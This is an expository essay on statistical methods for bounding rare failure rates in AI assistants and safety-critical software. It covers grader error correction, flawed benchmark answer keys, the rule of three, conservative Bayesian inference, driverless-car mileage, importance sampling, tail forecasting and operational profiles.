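Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

When failures are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 3 in 100,000, and the grader flags 90% of real failures and 0.1% of acceptable conversations. Among 100,000 conversations it flags about 103, of which 100 are false positives, so the company would report a failure rate 34 times too high. If an update doubled the true rate, the number of flags would rise only to 105, and nobody would notice because the count varies by chance by about 10 in either direction.

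Missed failures make the estimated failure rate too low. If a grader misses one failure in five but never raises a false alarm, then finding no flags in n conversations supports an upper bound of 3.75/n instead of 3/n.

### Correcting the count with an audit

A company rarely knows s and f, so people have to audit a sample of conversations and compare their verdicts with the grader's. The corrected rate then has three sources of sampling error, which Lee and colleagues combine in a variance formula. Restated for failures, it is

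variance ≈ [o(1 − o)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/b] / (s − f)²

Here o is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations that only the automatic grader judged, and a and b are the numbers of failures and acceptable conversations in the audit. The term with b is usually the largest when failures are rare, because an error in f affects almost every conversation.

If an assistant fails in 2% of conversations, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 6.7% of them, and the correction brings this back to 2%. If the grader judges 10,000 conversations and people audit another 1,000, the corrected rate has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 0.87 percentage points. Counting the failures in the 1,000 audited conversations, without using the grader, would give a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so in this case the grader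 makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected rate is more precise than human grading alone. If the grader is equally reliable on failures and on acceptable answers, and the failure rate is 2%, the grader must err less than about 1.9% of the time. At lower failure rates, its error rate must be below roughly the failure rate itself.

Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a service where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a small model was accurate enough. These comparisons favor automatic graders more than a search for rare failures would, because the correction works best when the rate it estimates is near 50%.

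Other corrections can be more precise. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adjusts the grader's overall rate by its average error in the audit. But Lee and colleagues show that this estimate is biased when failures are more common in the audit than in the test, which happens when auditors collect failures to study.

When failures are rare, a company can have people reread every conversation that the grader flags, which in the earlier example is 103 out of 100,000. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that the grader missed. If people also read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3 missed failures per 1,000 unflagged conversations, which is 100 times the true failure rate in the example.

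The company therefore needs separate evidence that the grader seldom misses a failure. It could insert 300 known failures among the conversations. If the grader flagged them all, the rule of three would put its sensitivity above 99%, provided the inserted failures resemble real ones.

An audit can also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one model's audit to correct another's scores without justification. For example, a grader that tends to accept long answers will miss more failures after an update that makes the assistant wordier. The correction also assumes the auditors' verdicts are right, but people overlook wrong answers too.

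### How often graders are wrong

Measured error rates are far above 0.1%. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded human audit of an automatic verifier for scientific computing tasks. The verifier accepted 2 of 100 bad submissions and rejected 2 of 100 good ones. A 2% error rate in each group is good for an automatic grader, but with so few submissions the 95% upper bound on each rate is about 6%. Judged by this verifier, an agent that never failed would appear to fail about 2% of the time.

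Grading against a fixed answer key has the same problem, because the key can be wrong. τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests AI agents as customer-service staff. In its airline section, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the answer keys and found some that break the policy. In one task, the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer does neither, but the key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

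*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that this audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If the grading rejected the right answer on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. Rabanser and colleagues dropped these tasks from their own tests, and accuracy on the remaining 26 was higher in every case.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately audited the 50 tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found errors in 25. Nine had keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0% on pass^5, the probability that all five runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

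Part of that rise may come from how the researchers searched. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and gave their automatic graders only failed runs, so they could find keys that reject good work but not keys that accept bad work. An audit that also covered successful runs might have lowered some scores.

The two audits disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks, so careful people can differ on whether a task is sound. Language models did worse. Of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged sound, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but these figures may be too high, because the human reviewers worked from a list that the models had drawn up.

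Repeating the tests does not average out such errors. A wrong answer key rejects the same good answer on every run, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of tasks than to the number of runs. Adding more graders may not help much either, since models often make the same mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four models judged 2,737 possible software flaws and were all wrong on 574 of them. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on about 120. Xingyu Zhao points out that agreement between graders can't reveal a bias they share, so a company also needs reference cases whose correct verdicts it has established another way.

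## Failure rates too small to measure by ordinary testing

The rule of three means that showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a given number of conversations takes about three times that many conversations without a failure. This is practical for a limit of one serious failure in 1,000 conversations. But if the phone company wants to show that its assistant discloses another customer's data less than once in ten million conversations, it needs about 30 million conversations without a disclosure, which is 15 years of traffic at two million conversations a year.

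### The limit described in 1993

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) describe this limit for software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's flight controls. The usual target for such systems is an average of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 342,000 years of running a single copy without a failure.

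Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They thought critical systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Faster testing helps most when a system rarely receives inputs in real use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with the same target that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing, and one that receives one input a day needs 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubted that many such systems could be tested that quickly, and pointed out that somebody also has to check every answer.

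Cheap computing has since made large tests easier, and a company can run a language model in thousands of sessions at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulated tests could now be very long, but argued that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the grader can be trusted.

Engineers also can't avoid the limit by repairing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. In test records that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command-and-control system, the mean time to failure more than tripled between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total test time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair tends to remove a fault that causes failures less often. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program's first six repairs and extended it to their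 strict target, and on that trend the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

### An even chance of another clean run

A clean test also supports only a weak prediction about future use. Suppose that, before the test, every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given pfd of p, the chance of n clean demands is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, it is

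∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance that 2n demands are all clean is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next n demands are clean when the first n were:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

Under a uniform prior, the chance that n clean conversations will be followed by another n is barely more than one half when n is large. After 10,000 clean conversations, the phone company has about an even chance of another 10,000 and about a 0.5% chance of another two million. Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for hours of operation. An assessor who starts from the same prior and wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

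They admitted that this prior is unrealistic, because it makes a terrible system no less likely than a good one. They then looked for priors that would give a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure. One such prior gives the system a 46% chance before any testing, so the test adds only four percentage points to what the assessor already believed.

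Such an opinion needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual kinds weak. One kind is the developer's record. If a team's last n products all proved ultra-reliable, and nothing else is known about the team, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing the target. Another kind is a mathematical proof that the program is correct, but the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining evidence would raise confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aviation needs.

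Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they rejected this reading in 2011 because the lowest failure rate anyone can support depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

Designers can also arrange the rest of a system so that the software does not need such a low failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original requirement allowed the reactor's shutdown software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware shutdown system for which engineers could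 claim higher reliability. Regulators accepted the less strict requirement, and later testing supported it.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

The same problem arises with driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

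Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to RAND's distance, but RAND's calculation also requires that nobody died and that the car stayed the same throughout. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together. Its rates imply about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

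With three crashes, the 95% upper bound is about 2.9 per 100 million miles, or one seventh of the human rate of 21. This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Fatal crashes are part of this category, so the same bound applies to them, but it is higher than the human figure of 1.09 deaths. These data therefore cannot show that the cars match human drivers on deaths. The comparison is rough because the figure of 1.09 covers the whole country, while Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

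Rates of more frequent events, such as crashes, are easier to compare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough for a useful estimate, whereas human drivers would be expected to cause about half a death over the same distance. The average does not hold everywhere, since Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had the higher crash rate in Austin. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had reservations about the comparison because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

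### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, a driverless car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Bayes' theorem combines such knowledge with test results, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few experts can supply one, and if a test produces no failures, the details they invent to fill the gaps can determine the conclusion.

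Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that an expert can defend. It searches all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs for the one that leads to the worst conclusion. Bishop and colleagues begin with an expert who states a single belief: with confidence 1 − x, the pfd is no higher than y. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and with probability x the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

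(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below one in 1,000, then x is 0.01, y is 0.001 and the result is about 1.1%. The 1% of doubt contributes ten times as much to that result as the claimed pfd. To support a failure probability of one in 1,000 on the next demand, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is below one in 10,000.

A short clean test improves this result greatly, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one demand. In the worst case, the expert's doubt now falls on a pfd high enough to do harm but low enough to have survived the test. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.010495 before testing and 0.000573 after 50 clean demands. In the worst case after those 50 demands, the expert's 1%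 doubt falls on a pfd of about 2%, and a system with that pfd has a 36% chance of passing all 50.

However long the test, the result never falls below y, because the expert has given no reason to expect a lower failure rate. It could fall below y if the expert also assigned some probability to the system having no faults, since each demand handled without failure makes this more likely. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief is plausible for a simple program with some formal proof of correctness, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

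The result also applies only to the next demand. A company cannot use it to calculate the chance of a million demands without a failure, because a different prior distribution is the worst case for that question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that reusing the worst case from one question to answer another gives overly optimistic results.

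### How prior confidence changes the mileage

This group, led by the Xingyu Zhao of the billing example, applied the method to RAND's question. Their assessor believes with probability θ that a car meets its makers' goal of ε deaths per mile, which is 100 times lower than the human rate p. After a test with no deaths, the worst case puts all of this belief on a car that exactly meets the goal and all of the doubt on a car just worse than a human driver. A good car gets through n miles without a death with probability exp(−εn), and a bad one with probability exp(−pn). The assessor reaches 95% confidence when the good car is 19 times as likely as the bad one:

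θ × exp(−εn) = 19 × (1 − θ) × exp(−pn)

Solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues report the mileage for prior beliefs of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other two rows.

| Confidence, before testing, that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in human-level safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
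| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with a prior belief of 50% needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. A strong prior belief reduces that distance by three quarters, and a weak one increases it by nearly three quarters.

With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the mileage the formula requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, whereas the exact binomial bound would require about 435 million. After a death, the worst case puts the 90% on a car that kills once in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow. Such a car is so unlikely to cause a death that seeing one is strong evidence for the bad car.

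They also considered a car that moves to a new city after driving 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car must drive about 19 million miles there without a death, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor's 90% belief was about the car in the first city, and the assessor is only 80% sure that the second is no more dangerous. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

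### Whether the prior carries the claim

In the last row of the table, the assessor needs no miles of driving, because the prior belief already amounts to the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to Bayesian claims in 1993, arguing that an assessor can be very confident in a system after a short test only if they were very confident in it beforehand. A manufacturer that wants its car on the road has an obvious reason to report 90% confidence.

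The reply is that the assessor has to state the belief openly, so a regulator can ask what supports it. The method also prevents the assessor from adding favourable assumptions about the rest of the distribution. Optimism about the goal ε helps little when the claimed failure rate p is close to it, because the required mileage becomes very large when p − ε is small. No amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal.

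This defends the calculation but not the number that goes into it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) concede that supporting strong enough prior beliefs about such cars "remains an unsolved problem". They place most hope in backup systems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify separately. A language model that gives billing advice has no equivalent backup, because a simple program can block an account number but cannot recognise every wrong explanation of a bill.

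The method is more useful for modest claims. Suppose an assessor has good grounds for 90% confidence that an assistant fails in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. About 830 clean conversations would then give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, whereas the rule of three would require about 3,000. The harm from misplaced confidence is limited because the company can run the longer test as a check, which nobody can do for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

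### Oversampling risky inputs

Testers can also get more information from each test by changing which inputs they use. Importance sampling deliberately includes too many of the inputs that seem likely to cause failures, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the frequency of input x in real use and g(x) is its frequency in the test, the estimate from n tests is

estimated pfd = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × fᵢ

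where fᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it does not. An input that is 100 times as common in the test as in real use counts for one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can include every input that might cause a failure.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns the account of a customer who has died, and the assistant mishandles one in 100 of these. If it makes no other mistakes, its pfd is one in a million, and an ordinary sample of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no failures. The company instead runs 10,000 test conversations, half of them about such accounts, and sees about 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

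50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = one in a million

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million conversations to be as precise.

The estimate is precise only for the risk the company already knew about. The other 5,000 test conversations represent 99.99% of real use, and each has a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would add 0.0002 to the estimate, making it about 200 times higher. If none of them fails, the failure rate for ordinary conversations could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, by the rule of three. The company can say accurately how much the accounts of dead customers contribute to the pfd, but it has not shown that the total is near one in a million.

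Setting the weights also requires knowing how common the risky inputs are. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a dead customer's account, but the company believes it is one in 10,000, the estimate will be ten times too low.

### Extending the tail

Importance sampling requires the tester to know in advance which inputs are risky. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) find risky queries by estimating the q in the pfd formula, which is the chance of a bad answer, for each query. A single answer shows only success or failure, but a tester can estimate q from many answers to the same query or from the probabilities that the model computes for each word.

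Jones and colleagues then look at how the largest value of q grows with the number of queries. They convert each value to a score,

s = −ln(−ln q)

which rises as q rises. For many distributions, the theory of extreme values predicts that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, the line is

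ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back to a probability.

If each probability is written as a power of ten, a straight line means that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a q of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a q of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it would shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

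| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest expected q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

If no query in a test of 1,000 has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, the prediction is that a service receiving 100,000 queries will get one with about a 1 in 60 chance of a bad answer.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried the method on Anthropic models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of up to 90,000. In the first experiments, the queries asked for harmful information that the models should refuse to give. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. The method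 gave too low a value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a service look safer than it is.

A second set of experiments was closer to accidental failure. Jones and colleagues gave a model instructions for ordinary jobs, such as assisting with sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was undesirable. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation.

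Tiny risks add up over many queries, so Jones and colleagues looked beyond the riskiest query and also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer. They combined the measured values of q with the extended line. Forecasts that started from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Ten data points are not many for such forecasts. If the test in the example above had happened to include a slightly riskier query, so that the highest q in 1,000 queries was 10^−3.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have almost quadrupled, from 0.017 to 0.064. A fit to ten scores varies less than a line through two, but Jones and colleagues accept that their results are sensitive to which queries are in the test. Their forecasts do not yet include a margin of uncertainty, so a company cannot use them as upper confidence bounds.

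Measuring q also takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million answers in total. In most experiments, they reduced the computation by calculating the probability of one particular bad answer, which misses the same answer in different words. Repeated sampling needs an accurate grader as well. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 makes a harmless query appear to have a q of about 0.001, which would hide every value in the first two rows of the table.

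Jones and colleagues tested their method on extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. They expect it to work for services with billions of queries, but this is hard to check. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty in 1993, warning that a model's accuracy at moderate failure rates is little reason to trust it at very low ones.

### Failures that the sample does not contain

Neither importance sampling nor tail extrapolation can detect a kind of failure that is absent from the sampled inputs. Suppose one billing conversation in 100,000 comes from a customer whose account the phone company has merged with someone else's, and the assistant always discloses the other person's data. This would cause about 20 disclosures over two million conversations, but a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such customer. A tester who has not thought of merged accounts will not oversample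 them. The ten highest values of q will come from other kinds of conversation, so the line through them will not reflect this fault.

Testers can search for such failures directly, for example with a program that adjusts its queries until the model gives a bad answer. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones by trying the wrong queries. But if a search or a customer's complaint reveals the problem with merged accounts, the company can count these accounts, test a few hundred of them and add the result to its estimate.

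## Matching the test sample to real use

The remedy for merged accounts works for every kind of conversation. The phone company can count how often each kind occurs, test each one separately and add up their contributions to the overall failure rate. If the counts are wrong, the estimated rate will be wrong too, no matter how many tests the company runs.

### Building an operational profile

To build a profile, engineers divide demands into non-overlapping classes that together cover all use. For conventional software, each class is usually an operation, which StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines as a major task that returns control to the system when complete. In an example from Musa (1999), handling an answered voice call for a subscriber without a pager makes up 18% of a call-forwarding service's use. A chat assistant has no fixed list of operations, so the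 phone company has to sort conversations by what the customer wants, and perhaps also by language or account type.

The company then counts each class in its logs, runs tests within each class and takes a weighted sum:

estimated pfd = Σ pᵢ × (failures in class i / tests in class i)

Here pᵢ is the share of logged conversations in class i. Suppose the company sorts 50,000 logged conversations into three classes and runs 1,000 tests in each.

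| Subject | Logged conversations | Share of use | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 30,000 | 60% | 2 | 0.12% |
| Higher bills | 15,000 | 30% | 10 | 0.30% |
| Charges abroad | 5,000 | 10% | 40 | 0.40% |
| All | 50,000 | 100% | 52 | 0.82% |

Dividing the 52 failures by the 3,000 tests would give 1.73%, which is more than twice as high. A third of the tests were about charges abroad, compared with a tenth of real conversations.

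Testers don't have to copy the frequencies of real use if they weight the results, as in importance sampling. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of tests when none of them fails. With a uniform prior, they estimate the pfd of a class as 1/(t + 2) after t clean tests. The weighted total is then lowest when the number of tests in each class is roughly proportional to the square root of its frequency. A class 100 times rarer than another gets about a tenth as many tests.

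Haensel and colleagues applied this to simulated cars on the street maps of Lübeck and Chandigarh, sorting driving conditions into 200 classes. The estimated risk rose when the cars moved from one city to the other, even though the software was the same and the calculation assumed it had passed every test. The second city had more of the conditions the engineers had tested least.

A new product has no usage logs, and an established product's logs leave out customers who gave up on the assistant and phoned instead. The usage profile can also change after the company has measured it.

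### Benchmarks and the mix of tasks

The mix of questions in a benchmark usually depends on how its makers collected them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that requires an operational profile. The researchers had no usage data, so they weighted four public benchmarks by size. Coding got 14.9% of the weight and reasoning 85.1%, only because the reasoning benchmarks contain more questions. They warn that such stand-ins are not suitable for real deployments.

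Two of the benchmarks test reading. BoolQ has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Both models are old, so their scores are here only to illustrate the method.

| Mix of tasks in use | GPT-4o, tasks answered correctly | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks answered correctly |
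|---|---|---|
| 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 87% | 89% |
| 48% BoolQ, 52% RACE-H (by benchmark size) | 72% | 87% |
| 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples from the first row to the last, while Sonnet 4.5's rises by less than half. A buyer who looked only at BoolQ would choose GPT-4o, which has the lower overall failure rate only if yes/no questions make up more than 97% of use.

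The mix matters even more over several tasks. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o has a 26% chance of getting ten in a row right with the first mix and a 0.5% chance with the last.

The 55.2% may be wrong, because GPT-4o ranks last of four models on RACE-H in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' table of scores but second in their description of the fitted curves. The weighted sum is calculated the same way whichever ranking is right.

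### Ranges of prior beliefs in HIP-LLM

HIP-LLM combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It treats domains as independent, but subdomains in the same domain share a prior distribution, so results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others.

The shared prior depends on the success rate the assessor expects in the domain and on how closely the subdomains should cluster around it. Few assessors could name exact values, so they give ranges, such as an expected success rate between 80% and 90%, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. The method repeats the calculation for many priors within the ranges and gives the lowest and highest results.

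A simpler calculation of the same kind treats the prior as a few imaginary test results. Suppose an assistant fails 3 of 10 real tests, and the assessor adds one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. The estimated failure rate then ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 real tests, the range is only 30.0% to 30.2%, because the imaginary results are few compared with the real ones.

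Such a range reflects disagreement about the prior but not sampling error. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 tests, HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 57.4% to 58.2%, missing the true rate. Its wider interval, which also allows for sampling error, ran from 54.5% to 61.0% and included the true rate. Both results used the correct profile. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead weighted the classes by benchmark size, the wider interval narrowed to 55.3–59.4%. So an assessor can't count on a wrong profile to widen the interval.

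The lowest value is also not a true worst case, because HIP-LLM, unlike conservative Bayesian inference, covers only priors of one mathematical form. Sharing results between subdomains is also risky. BoolQ and RACE-H are in the same domain, so if there were only a few tests of RACE-H, GPT-4o's high score on BoolQ would raise the estimate for RACE-H.

### A guarantee when the mix is wrong

A company that knows its profile only roughly can still limit the damage. Let tᵢ be the share of class i in the test, pᵢ its share in real use and qᵢ its failure probability, which must be the same in both. If no class is more than r times as common in use as in the test, then pᵢ ≤ r × tᵢ for every class, and

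pfd in use = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ Σ r × tᵢqᵢ = r × pfd in the test

Suppose r is 20. The phone company's 10,000 clean conversations gave an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 for the test's mix. The bound for real use is 60 in 10,000, which allows up to 12,000 failures a year instead of 600. To restore a bound of 3 in 10,000 for real use, the company would need 200,000 clean conversations.

The increase in pfd can come close to this limit. When the poor assistant described earlier moved to a company whose customers travel often, two-currency questions became 20 times as common and its pfd became about 17 times as high. The pfd would have become exactly 20 times as high if the assistant had failed only on those questions.

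The guarantee does not cover a class that is missing from the test. If tᵢ is zero and pᵢ is not, no value of r is large enough. Suppose the company launches a family tariff after it has collected its test conversations. The assistant could get every question about the tariff wrong without changing the test pfd. If the company knows that these questions make up at most 1% of use, it can assume that they all fail and add one percentage point to its bound. That addition is about 33 times the original bound of 3 in 10,000. If the company doesn't know their share, it has no useful bound. As Zhao notes, weighting cannot replace observations from parts of real use that the test left out.

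### A confidence bound for differing profiles

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated an upper confidence bound for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each class of demand is a type of accident, and the testers choose how many tests, nᵢ, to run in each. If no test fails, the failure probabilities that are compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfy, to a slightly cautious approximation,

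Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3

In other words, the test would have produced no more than three failures on average. The worst case puts all three in the class that is most common in use relative to its number of tests, so

upper bound = 3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

If the test has the same mix as real use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula becomes the rule of three. If the mixes differ, the bound is r times larger, as in the simple guarantee.

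In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, engineers run 3,000 tests across five classes of demand. They run only six tests in the rarest class because they expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If they are right, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, it is 51 times as common as they expected, so r is 51 and the formula gives a bound of 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%.

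Relatively few extra tests can protect the bound if a rare class turns out to be more common than expected. Suppose the share of any class might be ten percentage points higher than expected. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, the worst case is an increase in another class's share, and the bound rises to only 2.3 times its original value. With 300 more tests in each of the five classes, a 50% increase in the total, the original bound holds whichever class receives the extra demands.

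An engineer who knows only that no class makes up more than a certain share of use needs many more tests. If that share is one half and the target is one failure in 1,000, the formula requires 1,500 failure-free tests in every class, which means 7,500 tests for five classes and 150,000 for a hundred.

### Variation inside a class

These bounds assume that a class has the same failure probability in the test and in use. This assumption is hard to meet because a language model can answer one wording of a question correctly and an equivalent wording wrongly, and an image classifier can do the same with two pictures that a person could not tell apart. Zhao contrasts this with a calculator that ignores spaces and so gives the same answer to "17+25" however the user spaces it.

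Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of questions about charges abroad when customers write full sentences, but on 20% when they send fragments such as "euros charged twice??". If the testers write only full sentences, they will measure 1%. If 30% of customers send fragments, the real rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

The company could get every subject's share right and still underestimate this class almost sevenfold. In terms of the earlier guarantee, fragments are a class missing from the test.

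Zhao proposes adding a second distribution for each kind of demand, showing how often customers use different wordings, formats and attachments. Experiments that compare prompt formats cannot supply these frequencies, and neither can automatic paraphrases. Some paraphrases also change the question, even when their similarity scores are high. If a company draws its test conversations at random from real traffic, its sample already includes this variation, and adding the second distribution would count it twice.

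### Image classifiers and local robustness

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, had already combined the two kinds of frequency for image classifiers. The group included Zhao. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an observation about common image collections, in which pictures of different things are always at least a certain distance apart when compared pixel by pixel. For each cell, they estimate the chance that the next input falls in it and the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which measures local robustness. Then

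pfd = Σ (chance of cell i) × (share of cell i misclassified)

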